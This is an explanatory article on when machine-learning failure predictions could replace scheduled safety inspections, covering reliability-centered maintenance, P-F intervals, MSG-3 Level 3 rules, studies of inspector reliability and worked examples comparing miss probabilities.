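# When machine learning failure predictions may replace scheduled safety inspections

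## What scheduled inspections do and what a failure prediction changes

A scheduled safety inspection is a check of equipment at a fixed interval, counted in running hours, flights or calendar time, to find damage before it causes an accident. Airlines, railways, chemical plants and nuclear power stations depend on these inspections. Many now also collect sensor data from their equipment and use models, some built with machine learning, to predict failures. If the predictions are good, operators could do some inspections less often or stop them.

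When a jet engine bearing starts to break up, metal flakes come off its surface into the lubricating oil. Engine makers fit magnets, called magnetic chip detectors, in the oil lines to catch the flakes, and a mechanic periodically checks how much metal has collected on them. In an example from Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* (2025), the mechanic does this every 100 hours of engine flight time. The manufacturer then adds an oil debris monitor, a sensor that estimates how much metal is passing through the line and raises an alert above a set limit. The manufacturer could then extend the inspection interval to 500 hours, or drop the inspection and rely on the monitor.

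To judge either proposal, one has to know what the 100-hour inspection was protecting against and why somebody chose 100 hours.

### Reliability-centered maintenance

Well into the 1960s, airlines dealt with most failures by periodic overhaul, taking each unit apart after a set number of hours, whatever its condition. They believed that everything wears out and that more frequent overhaul therefore makes aircraft safer. But airline tests in the mid-1960s showed that scheduled overhaul of complex equipment had little or no effect on its reliability, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009), a manual for military aircraft. Overhaul was also very expensive. Rajamani repeats a comparison in which major structural inspections took 4 million hours of labour for the Douglas DC-8 and 66,000 for the much larger Boeing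 747, whose maintenance programme came out of a new way of choosing tasks.

F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines set out this new approach in full in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report for the US Department of Defense. Reliability-centered maintenance (RCM) starts from a system's functions. An analyst asks what the system does, how it can stop doing it, which mechanism could cause each of those failures, and what would follow. The mechanism, such as a fatigue crack in a gear tooth, is called the failure mode. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) illustrates why the last question matters with two exhaust fans of the same make and model. They can fail in exactly the same ways, but they need different maintenance if one ventilates a restroom and the other clears smoke during a fire.

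How effective a maintenance task must be depends on the consequences of the failure. These are classified by whether the crew would notice the failure during normal duties, and whether it could harm people or the environment, either directly or, if it stays hidden, in combination with a second failure. For a failure that threatens safety, the Ministry of Defence requires a task that reduces the probability to a tolerable level, or a redesign or change in operation if no task can. For a failure that only costs money, the task must also cost less than the failure. MSG-3, the airline industry's version of RCM, arranges questions of this kind in a decision diagram for new aircraft types.

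The conditional probability of failure is the chance that an item that has survived to a given age will fail in the next stretch of use. If that chance rises steeply at some age, it makes sense to replace the item shortly before then. Nowlan and Heap are best known for finding that many items have no such wear-out age. NASA compares their results with those of a 1973 Swedish study and a 1982 US Navy study, and puts random failures, meaning those unrelated to age, at between 77 and 92 percent of the total across the three. NASA also shows the lives of thirty identical ball bearings that testers ran until they failed. The lives differ so widely that no single replacement age would work, because an early one would throw away good bearings and a late one would come after many had failed.

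These percentages may not hold for other equipment. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that about 90 percent of sampled items in general have no identifiable wear-out age, but that 20 percent of the items in the 1982 Navy study did have one, partly because of corrosion at sea. It also describes how the Navy's submarine maintenance planning office later built its own age curves from submarine records and again found that random failure predominated. However, the Navy had traditionally renewed components well before it expected them to wear out, so those records cannot show how the components would have performed at older ages. NASA keeps fixed intervals for parts subject to abrasion, corrosion or metal fatigue.

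"Random" here means only that a part's age is a poor guide to when it will fail. A bearing may start to break up early or late in its life and, in both cases, may shed metal for many hours before it seizes. Inspection and failure prediction both rely on detecting the damage during that warning period.

### The kinds of maintenance task

In RCM, each failure mode has a short list of possible tasks. The lightest is servicing, which means cleaning, greasing and topping up fluids. The equipment's design determines what servicing it needs, and predicting failures doesn't remove that need.

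Restoration and discard both happen at a fixed age, regardless of the item's condition. In restoration, a workshop brings the item back to a set standard, and in discard, a new item replaces it. Both make sense only if the item has a wear-out age and most items reach it. For failures that threaten safety, the Ministry of Defence is stricter and wants an age below which it expects no failures.

Run to failure means deliberately leaving an item alone until it breaks. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) allows it where the item is not critical to safe operation and the cost of a breakdown is acceptable. NASA's examples include restroom fans and small non-critical electric motors.

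Checks for hidden failures apply mainly to protective devices, such as the emergency system that lowers an aircraft's undercarriage when the normal one fails. Nobody notices if an idle device has stopped working, so the usual check is to operate it. This limits how long the device can stay broken, but doesn't prevent or predict the failure. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a protective function that fails 100 hours into a 500-hour period. With one check at the end, the function is available for 20 percent of the time. Checking every 250 hours raises that to 70 percent, and checking every 125 hours raises it to 95 percent.

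The same reasoning gives a planning formula. If failures arrive at random, a device that fails between two checks has on average been dead for about half the interval, so

interval = 2 × mean time between failures × tolerated share of time unavailable.

In the Ministry's worked example, 50 aircraft each fly 300 hours a year for four years, a total of 60,000 hours, and routine tests find no failure of the emergency undercarriage system. The analyst assumes one failure to avoid dividing by zero. If the system must be available 98 percent of the time, the interval between tests is 2 × 60,000 × 0.02, or 2,400 hours. This approximation holds only when the tolerated unavailability is 5 percent or less. Prediction models work less well on devices like this because sensors on a mechanism that never moves yield little data about whether it would move when needed.

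Inspection proper is the search for signs that a failure is already under way. It ranges from a general look at arm's length, to close examination with a strong light or magnifying lens, to ultrasonic testing and looking inside machinery with an optical probe called a borescope. It also includes functional checks, which measure an item's performance against set limits. Failure predictions are a possible alternative to this work because both depend on an early sign of failure.

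An inspection is worth doing only if three conditions are met. The failure mode must give a warning sign that people can define and recognise. The time between the sign and the failure must be measurable and consistent enough to plan around. Staff must be able to inspect often enough to find the sign while there is still time to act. If any of these conditions is not met, inspecting more carefully will not help.

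### The P-F interval

The P-F interval is the time from the point at which a developing failure first becomes detectable (P) to the failure itself (F).

| Engine hours | State of the bearing | What the mechanic finds on the chip detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A crack forms under the surface | Nothing |
| 1,200 | The surface starts to flake (P) | The first visible metal |
| 1,500 | The bearing seizes (F) | Too late to help |

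The P-F interval is 300 hours. A mechanic who inspects every 100 hours will make the first inspection after P within 100 hours, leaving at least 200 hours to change the bearing. If that inspection misses the metal, the next one still leaves time to change it. For this reason, the Ministry of Defence wants safety inspections spaced at less than half the shortest likely P-F interval. Half of 300 is 150, so inspecting every 100 hours is within the limit.

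If a bearing like this one is inspected only every 500 hours, the inspections no longer give adequate protection by themselves. If flaking is equally likely to begin at any moment between two inspections, the 300-hour warning period will include an inspection only 60 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of failures would begin and end between inspections. Protection therefore depends mainly on the monitor, and the mechanic's inspections serve to catch slower failures and to guard against the monitor having stopped working.

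The rule uses the *shortest* likely interval between a bearing's first flake and its seizure, because some bearings fail much faster than average. The average could be 300 hours, for example, even if one bearing in ten seizes after 80 hours.

Point P also depends on the detection method. Specialist techniques such as ultrasonic testing can find damage earlier, so the Ministry of Defence treats them as a way to lengthen the P-F interval. A continuous monitor also removes the wait between inspections. But its P may come later than the mechanic's, for instance if the sensor cannot register particles below a certain size. Continuous monitoring makes up for a late P only if enough time remains afterwards to get the engine to a workshop.

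### How a failure prediction is made

Rajamani divides health monitoring into sensing, acquisition, transmission, analysis and action. In the oil debris case, the sensor produces an electrical signal when metal passes it. Equipment on the aircraft records the signal and transmits it, often to computers on the ground. Software then reduces the signal to a *feature*, a number relevant to the failure mode, such as the quantity of metal per hour. A model computes a *score* from one or more features, which may be a simple distance from normal or a probability of failure within a stated time. A score beyond a chosen limit produces an *alert*. A person then has to act on the alert, for example by looking at the chip detector, grounding the aircraft or ordering a bearing.

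Every step in monitoring a machine remotely can fail. A sensor can stop working without anyone noticing, a data transfer can fail, and an alert can go unread over a weekend. The Ministry of Defence points out that maintenance staff may have to schedule a task just to download the data, so an operator who drops one recurring job may take on another. If the download is late, a bearing goes unchecked, just as it would if a mechanic missed an inspection.

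The models themselves do four rather different things.

*Threshold monitoring* compares a measurement with a limit, as the debris monitor does, and needs no machine learning. The limit determines whether an alert comes soon after P, as a prediction must, or only at F. The Ministry of Defence does not count cockpit warnings and alarms as a form of inspection, because they normally signal that a function has already failed.

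*Anomaly detection* uses a model trained on data from healthy equipment. The model learns how measurements usually move together and scores departures from that pattern, such as an oil temperature that would be normal at full power but is odd at idle. It needs no examples of failure, which is a considerable advantage where failures are rare. However, a high score may come from a failing bearing, a failing sensor or just an unusual flight, and it takes further investigation to tell which.

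*Fault classification* assigns the data to a specific failure mode, such as a flaking bearing or a worn gear. To train such a model, engineers need reliably diagnosed examples of each fault. Rajamani regards the findings of workshops that take the equipment apart as the most direct confirmation of the diagnosis. The model has no category for a failure mode missing from its training data and may well classify it as something harmless.

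*Remaining-life estimation* estimates the operating time left before failure. It needs either histories of items that ran to failure or a sound physical account of how the damage grows. A diagram from Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory in the NASA guide shows how the precision of the estimate changes as the damage develops. When monitoring first detects degradation, engineers can be confident only that the remaining life exceeds some minimum, so a specific figure such as "400 hours left" deserves little trust at that stage. Later, they know that life is limited but cannot predict its end precisely enough to be useful. In the third stage, the estimate is good enough to act on. In the final stage, failure may come at any moment, and someone should already have acted.

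When deciding about an inspection, the operator mainly needs to know whether the part will last until the next opportunity to deal with it. A well-placed threshold on a good measurement can settle that better than a remaining-life estimate with wide error bounds, so remaining-life estimation does not automatically rank above the other three.

### Four degrees of reliance

An operator can give any of these models more or less responsibility. Applied to the chip detector, the choices look like this:

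| Degree of reliance | The 100-hour inspection | If the monitor misses a failing bearing |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds to inspections | Continues as before | The mechanic can still find it within 100 hours of the first visible metal |
| The model lengthens their interval | Moves to every 500 hours | The mechanic can find it only if the bearing lasts until the next visit |
| The model triggers them | Happens only after an alert | Nobody looks |
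| The model replaces them | Ends, and an alert leads straight to repair or removal | Nobody looks |

When a prediction triggers an inspection, a mechanic still examines the part before anyone takes an engine off a wing. This protects against false alarms but not against missed failures, because the mechanic examines the part only if the model has flagged it. The large increase in risk comes with the move from the second row to the third, which eliminates the last inspection that does not depend on the model.

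Rajamani calls the combination of the monitor and a 500-hour inspection "hybrid", and calls the monitor a fully self-contained alternative once the inspection is removed. Airlines mostly use arrangements listed higher in the table. Meissner and colleagues find that current uses are largely limited to non-critical tasks or preventing unplanned breakdowns, and that some monitoring systems have added maintenance work that was not in the traditional schedule.

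The first degree leaves every required task in place. The other three each change one, and if the inspection is mandatory, the operator needs a *maintenance credit*, which is a regulator's permission to change, extend or drop a required maintenance task based on monitoring. Engineers also use the term for the amount saved. In Rajamani's calculation, monitoring removes four of the five inspections in every 500 hours, a credit of 400 hours, and the operator then compares the labour saved with the cost of acquiring an engine with the monitor. An engine designed with the monitor from the beginning has no older inspection to compare against, so Rajamani uses the term *airworthiness credit* instead.

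### Why operators want the change, and why others resist it

The obvious reason to replace scheduled inspections is to save money. Meissner and colleagues put maintenance at up to 20 percent of an airline's direct operating cost. Rajamani, citing the airline association IATA, reports that airlines worldwide spent $94 billion on maintenance in 2023, about 11 percent of their total expenses. According to Meissner and colleagues, the vast majority of inspections reveal no defect and leave the aircraft unchanged.

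The fact that inspections rarely find anything is a strong argument against them on cost. It is a weaker argument on safety than it looks, because an inspection that guards against a rare and deadly failure should find nothing nearly every time. A thousand clean chip detectors could mean that the inspection is unnecessary, or that the failure it guards against has not happened yet. The clean record does show how much labour each discovery takes, and an operator can fairly ask whether the same labour would prevent more accidents elsewhere.

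The second reason does concern safety, because maintenance work can damage equipment or leave it wrongly assembled. NASA warns that scheduled overhaul often raises the overall failure rate of complex items by returning a stable system to the early period when assembly faults appear. Aviation Week's *New H160 Maintenance, HUMS Algorithms After Brazil Ditching* describes an accident in January 2026, when an Airbus H160 helicopter came down in the sea off Brazil. Investigators traced it to improper work on the rotor. Airbus responded with new maintenance procedures and new algorithms for the helicopter's health and usage monitoring system, which suggests that it saw room for improvement in both. The argument applies most strongly to intrusive tasks. Looking at a fuselage panel from a metre away is very unlikely to damage it, but checking a chip detector may mean opening an oil system that someone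 then has to close properly.

Monitoring also gives maintenance staff advance notice of a failure, so they can obtain parts and choose a convenient time for the repair, which NASA counts as a benefit. A periodic inspection allows this only if it happens to catch the fault early.

Opponents of replacing inspections with predictions argue first that sensors detect only what someone chose to measure. A debris monitor detects metal in oil, but a mechanic who opens the engine cover to reach the chip detector may also see a chafed cable, a weeping pipe joint or a rag left by the last shift. Alongside the tasks that RCM produces, the Ministry of Defence prescribes zonal surveys, which are general visual examinations of a whole area of the aircraft, partly to cover structure and components that the RCM analysis did not address. By requiring these surveys, the ministry implicitly accepts that the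 list of failure modes is incomplete, and a model built from that list will have the same gaps.

Supporters of monitoring can reasonably argue that the zonal survey would still reveal the chafed cable if the chip detector inspection were dropped, but that depends on access. If checking the chip detector was the only reason anyone opened that cover between major overhauls, dropping the inspection also ends the incidental looks behind the cover, which no document ever listed as a task.

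The value of those incidental looks is hard to establish. The Ministry of Defence notes that ordinary inspections usually record only a pass or a fail, not the item's exact condition. A mechanic who tightens a loose clamp in passing may write nothing down. An operator can therefore count the hours an inspection takes far more easily than the faults it catches by accident. Before dropping an inspection, the operator could ask its mechanics to spend a year or so logging everything they notice while the cover is open, including anything unrelated to the bearing.

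## Choosing which inspections a model could replace

Most inspections guard against several failure modes at once, and a model may detect only some of them. *Effectiveness Evaluation Method Using System of Systems Architecture Description* (Koizum and Kogiso, 2024) gives the example of an airliner's tyres. Every three days, a mechanic inspects them for surface damage and checks their pressure. If the manufacturer fits sensors that raise an alert when a tyre is low or leaking, the airline can drop the pressure check. A mechanic still has to inspect the surface, because a pressure sensor cannot detect a cut that has not yet let any air out.

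Each task takes one person six minutes, so dropping one saves only about 12 hours a year, and the mechanic must still walk out to the wheels. Both tasks take place while the aircraft is idle overnight, so the airline gains no flying time, and it has to pay for the sensors. An operator can find this out before anyone tests the model's performance, by comparing what the inspection can find with what the model can detect.

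### Screening an inspection

The operator starts by listing every failure mode that the inspection can find. The RCM or MSG-3 analysis behind the task is a better source for this than the mechanic's instructions, because it names the failure modes that led the analysts to choose the task, while the instructions may consist of little more than "inspect gearbox". Manufacturers sometimes merge tasks from separate analyses, so one line in a maintenance programme can have several analyses behind it. Maintenance records may contain failure modes that the analysts did not foresee, and experienced mechanics may know of others that nobody wrote down.

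Next, engineers mark the failure modes that the model can detect. For each one, they should be able to name the measurement that changes, explain why the damage changes it, and show that it changes early enough for someone to act. Anomaly detection needs the same work, because the model might respond to almost anything and a supplier could otherwise mark every failure mode as detectable. IATA's *From Aircraft Health Monitoring to Aircraft Health Management* (2023) warns that detecting anomalies is not the same as diagnosing faults.

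Replacing the inspection would remove the protection against the unmarked failure modes. The operator classifies each of these by its consequences, using the RCM questions about who would notice the failure and what harm it could do. If the failure would only cost money, the operator may decide to let the item fail. If it could hurt someone, the operator has to keep part of the inspection or put something else in its place.

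### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A gearbox drives a cooling-water pump in a chemical plant. Every three months the plant stops the pump for four hours while a mechanic opens the gearbox, examines it inside and out, and starts the standby oil pump, which has to take over if the main oil pump fails. Sensors already record vibration, oil temperature and metal in the oil, and a supplier offers a model that uses all three.

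| Failure mode | How the mechanic finds it | How the model detects it | Warning before failure | If nobody catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing surface flakes | Sees metal in the oil | Metal in the oil, vibration | 5 weeks | The gearbox seizes and cooling stops |
| Gear teeth wear | Sees worn teeth | Vibration | 6 months | Teeth break and cooling stops |
| Coupling goes out of line | Measures the alignment | Vibration | 6 months | Bearings wear out early |
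| Oil cooler clogs | Sees the dirt | Oil temperature | 6 months | Hot oil damages the bearings |
| Shaft seal leaks | Sees oil on the casing | Not detected | Depends on the leak | Oil drips on a hot pipe and may catch fire |
| Standby oil pump will not start | Starts it | Not detected | None | Nothing, until the main oil pump fails |

The model could be an improvement for the bearings. A five-week warning period includes a quarterly visit only about 38 percent of the time (5 weeks out of 13), so the inspection already misses most bearing failures. For the seal and the standby pump, replacing the inspections would remove what protection the plant has. The model covers four of the six rows, but that count is a poor measure of safety because one of the other two failures could start a fire.

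The plant has three ways to deal with each of the remaining failure modes:

| Failure mode | Keep a reduced inspection | Add a sensor | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft seal leaks | Look at the outside of the casing every month | Measure the oil level | Put a shield over the hot pipe |
| Standby oil pump will not start | Start it every month | Start it automatically every week and measure the oil pressure | Run the two oil pumps in turn |

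An oil-level sensor would do little to prevent a fire, because a small amount of oil on a hot pipe may be enough to start one while hardly changing the level. A shield removes the fire danger without stopping the leak. The remaining risk would then be running low on oil, which a level sensor detects.

A pressure sensor can't show whether the standby pump works while the pump is idle, so the plant would also need an automatic test. Running the two pumps in turn may be better. If they change over every week, each one gets tested in normal service, and a failure doesn't stay hidden because staff notice at the next changeover that the pump won't start.

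The reduced inspection needs no new equipment. A mechanic can look over the casing and start the standby pump in 15 minutes, while the cooling pump is running. Doing this monthly takes 3 hours a year instead of 16, and both checks happen three times as often. But nobody opens the gearbox any more, so the plant has to be confident that its list of failure modes was complete.

### The MSG-3 decision logic

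When a manufacturer develops a new aircraft type, working groups that include airlines and regulators go through similar questions using MSG-3. They list the possible failures and their causes, as in any RCM analysis, and then carry out two levels of analysis.

At Level 1, the group places each failure in one of five categories, numbered 5 to 9 (Weiss, 2018, *Maintenance of Tomorrow The AHM path from Airbus' Perspective*). Failures that the crew would notice go into category 5 if they affect safety, 6 if they affect operations and 7 if they only cost money. Hidden failures go into category 8 if they affect safety and 9 if they do not.

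At Level 2, the group looks for a task that is both *applicable*, meaning it can work against this cause of failure, and *effective*, meaning it reduces risk or cost enough to be worth doing. The group also decides how often to do the task. The chosen tasks go into the Maintenance Review Board Report, which each airline uses to develop its own schedule.

The group often chooses no task at all. Weiss, then in charge of systems maintenance programmes at Airbus, put the share of system failures without a scheduled task at about 63 percent. A model that predicts one of these failures has no inspection to replace. It may still prevent delays, and the airline gives up no protection by trying it.

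### Level 3: Issue Papers 180 and 197

The International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), where aviation regulators meet manufacturers and airlines, sets the rules for applying MSG-3 and publishes its decisions as issue papers. Issue Paper 180 (April 2018, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency) added an optional Level 3 for aircraft health monitoring. Issue Paper 197 amended it in May 2021 to clarify which features of a monitoring system need approval from the staff who certify the aircraft type. According to IATA, the 2022 revision of MSG-3 includes the new level.

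At Level 3, the working group takes a task from Level 2 and considers whether monitoring could do the same job. If monitoring can replace the whole task, the result is an *alternative*. If it can replace only part, the result is a *hybrid*. Otherwise the task stays as it was. The manufacturer has to prepare material for this, including the measured parameters, the P-F interval and details of the software.

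Any monitoring equipment the manufacturer adds also goes through MSG-3, because it can fail too. In the tyre example, Koizum and Kogiso put a failure of the pressure monitor in category 6, since the crew would notice it, and selected no scheduled task for it.

Meissner and colleagues, who reviewed both issue papers, find that the Level 3 diagram covers effectiveness and the lead time of alerts. Lead time is the time between the alert and the failure. It is shorter than the P-F interval if the alert comes after the damage first becomes detectable.

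Engineers can gain lead time by setting an alert limit lower than the aircraft's own, as in an example from Weiss. An airliner's inerting system feeds nitrogen-rich air into the fuel tanks to reduce the risk of an explosion. Sensors measure the oxygen left in the air from each separation module, and at 9 percent the aircraft produces a message that can affect whether it may depart. Airbus's monitoring raises an alert at 6 percent. If the oxygen level then rose by, say, 0.1 percentage points a week, the airline would have 30 weeks to replace the module before the message appeared. The existing task was to replace the module at a fixed interval, whatever its condition.

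Effectiveness is much less clear. Meissner and colleagues find that Level 3 requires the monitoring to be effective but sets no performance requirement and gives no method for demonstrating effectiveness. A working group therefore can't tell whether catching 90 percent of failures is enough or whether it needs to catch 99.9 percent. Issue Paper 180 also excludes the qualification of the hardware and software on the aircraft and on the ground.

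The order of the steps caused another problem. According to meeting notes from IMRBPB (2023), Boeing's representative warned that the logic could force a group to choose an ineffective hybrid. Monitoring might cover one minor cause of failure while the most critical cause still needed the standard task. In the gearbox example, the plant would monitor the coupling, but the mechanic would still stop the pump and open the cover to check the bearings.

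The board responded with Issue Paper 211, which moves the effectiveness check to the end, when the group knows whether it has an alternative or a hybrid. One delegate asked how to evaluate effectiveness. Boeing's representative replied that the group had to assess the separate analyses together, which does not settle what counts as effective. EASA lists sixteen later issue papers, up to May 2026, and none has health monitoring in its title.

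Level 3 also has a narrow scope. A participant quoted in the IMRBPB (2022) notes pointed out that the change applied only to aircraft systems, not to structure or zonal surveys. A representative of the Chinese manufacturer COMAC thought it might have limited use with current technology. A year later, the helicopter industry's group told the board that it had little interest in Level 3, because most of the components it monitors have failures in categories 5 and 8, the two safety categories, which are outside the scope. An inspection that guards against an accident is therefore generally not a candidate for Level 3, however good the model is.

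### Which tasks suit replacement

The best candidates are inspections for gradual damage that changes something measurable long before the failure. The inerting module is a good example because its performance declines over time, a sensor measures the oxygen directly, and the airline has time to order a new module.

A P-F interval is long enough if it gives the operator time to respond. Suppose that the fastest-failing bearings in an engine seize 80 flight hours after the first flake, and that the aircraft flies 10 hours a day, so the airline has eight days. If staff take a day to read and confirm the alert and five days to obtain a replacement engine, the airline has two days to spare. If the aircraft is at a remote airport and the engine takes ten days to arrive, the airline must ground the aircraft until the engine comes. The prediction may still prevent an accident, but the airline loses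 much of the saving.

The signal also has to be dependable. In the tyre example, the system measures pressure only on the ground, because the tyre's temperature needs to be stable. Routine work can also hide a fault. For example, someone who tops up a soft tyre removes the evidence that it was losing air. Koizum and Kogiso note that the system may not detect a leak if a mechanic services the tyre outside the plan.

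When a part fails suddenly, neither a model nor an inspector can predict it. An inspection can find such a failure only after it has happened. For instance, a mechanic may discover that one of two brackets has snapped and the other is carrying the whole load. To replace that inspection, a model would have to detect the broken bracket before the second one breaks. If no sensor responds to the change in load, the inspection has to stay.

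A model can't replace inspections for hidden failures that leave no trace in operating data, such as a failure of the standby oil pump. Many hidden failures do leave a trace. For example, Koizum and Kogiso classify low tyre pressure as hidden because the crew would not notice it, but a sensor can easily measure it.

External damage is harder to deal with. *Route to Condition Based Maintenance in the Commercial Aviation Industry*, an Airbus paper on aircraft structures by Daverschot, van Doeselaar and colleagues, distinguishes monitoring an aircraft's use from detecting damage. Engineers can use records of flights, weights and accelerations to estimate how much of its fatigue life each aircraft has used up, and could adjust its inspections accordingly. Those records will not normally reveal a dent from a baggage loader. The first Airbus A300 recorded fewer than 100 parameters and the A350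 records 3,500, but the increase helps only if at least one parameter changes when the dent appears.

Some outside events do show up in the data. After an unusual landing, engineers can estimate the loads on the landing gear and airframe from flight parameters. Daverschot and colleagues describe fast machine learning models that make these estimates at the airline and help staff decide what the aircraft needs before it flies again. Such a model helps to decide when an inspection is necessary but does not detect the damage itself.

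If damage is hard to measure, its cause may be easier to measure. When a delegate at the 2023 IMRBPB meeting asked about corrosion sensors, Delta Air Lines' representative replied that some existed but that moisture sensors were an easier place to start. An airline could fit them where it expects corrosion, then open and clean the area when they detect moisture, before the metal corrodes. It would still need inspections to find corrosion in unexpected places.

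### Incidental findings

Mechanics also notice defects they were not looking for, such as a chafed cable behind an engine cover. Anyone using the screening procedure can easily overlook these findings, because they don't belong to any failure mode the inspection was meant to cover.

At the same 2023 meeting, the board discussed problems with the placards and markings that aircraft must carry, which EASA had received reports about. Many people expected mechanics to notice these defects without a specific task. A representative of the manufacturer Embraer recalled preparing an MSG-3 analysis of placards years earlier, which was rejected on the grounds that zonal surveys covered them.

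EASA's delegates doubted this. One argued that a mechanic may well spot a worn label, but that a missing label is harder to notice. An industry consultant replied that a zonal survey includes checking that things are present, and that a trained inspector should recognise what is missing. Hong Kong's delegate thought it unfair to leave this to training. Some airlines had already written their own placard checks and did them every six months. An operator that drops an inspection may likewise find that others relied on it for something nobody had written down.

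The usual figures on inspection results don't show how much would be lost. Weiss and IATA both put the share of scheduled system tasks that find nothing at around 90 percent. The remaining tenth may include both the defects the task was meant to find and others the mechanic happened to see. The figure could also omit some incidental findings, because a mechanic who notices a chafed cable while checking a chip detector may report it as a separate defect and record the check itself as clean.

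If an operator's mechanics log the defects they notice, the operator can add them to the screening table and record which other task would find each one, and how soon. A chafed cable may be acceptable if another job will expose it next month. If nobody else will open the cover over it for two years, the operator could keep a short general inspection of the area, at an interval based on how quickly such defects get worse.

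In 2023 Airbus proposed adding remote visual tools to the MSG-3 definition of a general visual inspection, which requires the inspector to be within touching distance. A camera could show a chafed cable, but not whether a clamp moves when someone pushes it. Southwest Airlines' representative objected that the proposal assumed the new method would find failures as effectively as the existing one, and EASA wanted an assessment of how the change would affect the rest of the MSG-3 analysis. The industry group withdrew the proposal.

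## Comparing the model with the inspection it would replace

The objection to remote cameras follows from the usual rule that a change to an inspection must leave the aircraft at least as safe as before. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes the same position on health monitoring. Its guidance, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), describes monitoring as a way to save money "while maintaining or enhancing operational safety".

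To apply this equivalence standard, an operator needs to know how many dangerous faults the model and the inspection each miss. Hardly anyone has this figure for the inspection, though suppliers readily offer one for the model. A mechanic who overlooks a flaking bearing writes the same "no defect found" as one who examines a sound bearing, so maintenance records can't show how often inspections miss faults. Drury and Spencer, in *Human Factors and the Reliability of Airframe Visual Inspection* (1997), called studies of the subject "still rare". Without a measured figure, engineers often assume that inspectors find everything, according to See, Drury and colleagues in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*.

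MSG-3 instead requires a task to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, whatever the previous task achieved. The two standards can lead to different decisions. If an inspection misses a third of all faults, a model that misses a quarter is an improvement, but the remaining risk may still be too high. A model that misses three faults in a thousand is worse than an inspection that misses one, although a regulator might have accepted the model on a new design. The equivalence standard is easier to apply because nobody has to say how many accidents are acceptable, but it carries over any flaws in the old inspection.

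### How reliable inspectors are

More than 80 percent of inspections on large airliners are visual. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes a realistic test of them. Sandia National Laboratories invited twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines to examine its own Boeing 737, along with test panels containing cracks of known length. Each inspector had two days for ten tasks and worked from job cards, while monitors filmed the work and noted every reported defect. Two of the tasks allow a direct count:

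| Task | Cracks present | Found, from worst to best inspector | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivets in the test panels | 117 cracks | 22 to 77 | 2 to 40, at 382 sound rivet sites |
| Tie-clips in the top of the fuselage | 24 cracked clips | 12 to 21 | 1 to 12, among 74 sound clips |

Tie-clips are small structural fittings that airlines must check under an airworthiness directive, a binding order from the regulator. Eleven of the inspectors checked the clips, and on average they found 70 percent of the cracked ones.

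On the test panels, eleven inspectors had a 90 percent chance of finding a crack once it reached a length that varied by inspector from 0.16 to 0.36 inches. The twelfth needed 0.91 inches, which Meissner and colleagues quote as if it were the whole group's result. The videos show that this inspector noticed cracks about as often as several others but dismissed more than half of them. On the aircraft itself, the same person found all but one of the most obvious flaws, which was among the best results. Skill at one task did not reliably predict skill at another, so an operator has to measure how well inspectors perform the particular inspection it wants to drop.

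When setting inspection intervals, manufacturers and airlines don't expect inspectors to find cracks as small as many of these, so the results don't mean that the airlines' aircraft were unsafe. A comparison with a model should be based on how often inspectors find damage that is large enough to detect but still small enough to leave time for a repair.

Working conditions also make a large difference to detection rates. Meissner and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Erhart and colleagues varied the light and dirt on a dented composite aircraft specimen. Inspectors found about 70 percent of small dents on dirty, badly lit surfaces and up to 96 percent of larger dents on clean, well-lit ones. In an older experiment on visual search, Williams and Borow varied the speed of the search, the amount of visual clutter and the direction of movement. Detection ranged from 70 percent in the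 worst case to 98 percent in the best.

More time helps, but with diminishing returns. A common approximation for the chance of finding a defect within a search time *t* is

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the average time needed to find it. *T* is longer for a large area or a faint defect. If *T* is 5 minutes, an inspector has a 63 percent chance of success after 5 minutes, 86 percent after 10 and 95 percent after 15. Meanwhile, the inspector also has more time to mistake a harmless scratch for a crack. Colin Drury found that misses fall exponentially as inspection time increases, while false alarms rise in a straight line. At some point, extra minutes therefore do more harm than good. Drury's *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) drew on seven studies, with similar results whatever the product.

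However, the Flight Safety Foundation (1996) describes simulated aircraft inspections in which Thackray found no relationship between speed and accuracy. In the FAA trial, the time inspectors spent on the test panels didn't predict their results either, although those who worked more slowly across all the tasks found more of the cracked tie-clips. One likely reason is that a slow inspector may be either thorough or unsure, so comparing different people mixes the effect of time with the effect of skill. Drury's curves instead describe what happens when inspectors have more or less time for the same job.

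Even trained inspectors can raise many false alarms. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, but also 35 percent of the good ones.

The large number of defects in all these tests probably makes inspectors look better than they would in service. About a quarter of the tie-clips on the Boeing were cracked, whereas a working mechanic may go years without seeing a cracked one. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) found the usual pattern, in which inspectors detect a smaller share of faults as faults become rarer. Faster feedback on their performance halved the share they missed. But such feedback is hard to give in aircraft maintenance, where a missed crack may not be found until long afterwards.

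Experience can partly make up for this. Eleven of the twelve inspectors in the FAA trial found two cracks in an area most of them knew to be a chronic problem, and several predicted the cracks before looking. But experience can also narrow a search. One inspector fetched a magnifying glass to look for a crack known from past experience, and missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above it.

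### A worked comparison

The figure to compare is the *miss probability*, the chance that nobody catches a developing failure in time to act, over its whole P-F interval. The following example is invented. A gearbox fault has a P-F interval of 600 running hours. A mechanic inspects every 200 hours, so three inspections fall within the interval, and each has a 90 percent chance of finding the fault. If the three inspections are independent, meaning that a miss at one makes a miss at the next no more likely, the chance of missing the fault every time is

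0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

A supplier offers a model that catches 95 percent of these faults. It misses 5 percent, fifty times the 0.1 percent that the inspections miss. The model's 95 percent covers the whole warning period, while the mechanic's 90 percent covers a single visit, so comparing the two figures directly leads to the wrong choice.

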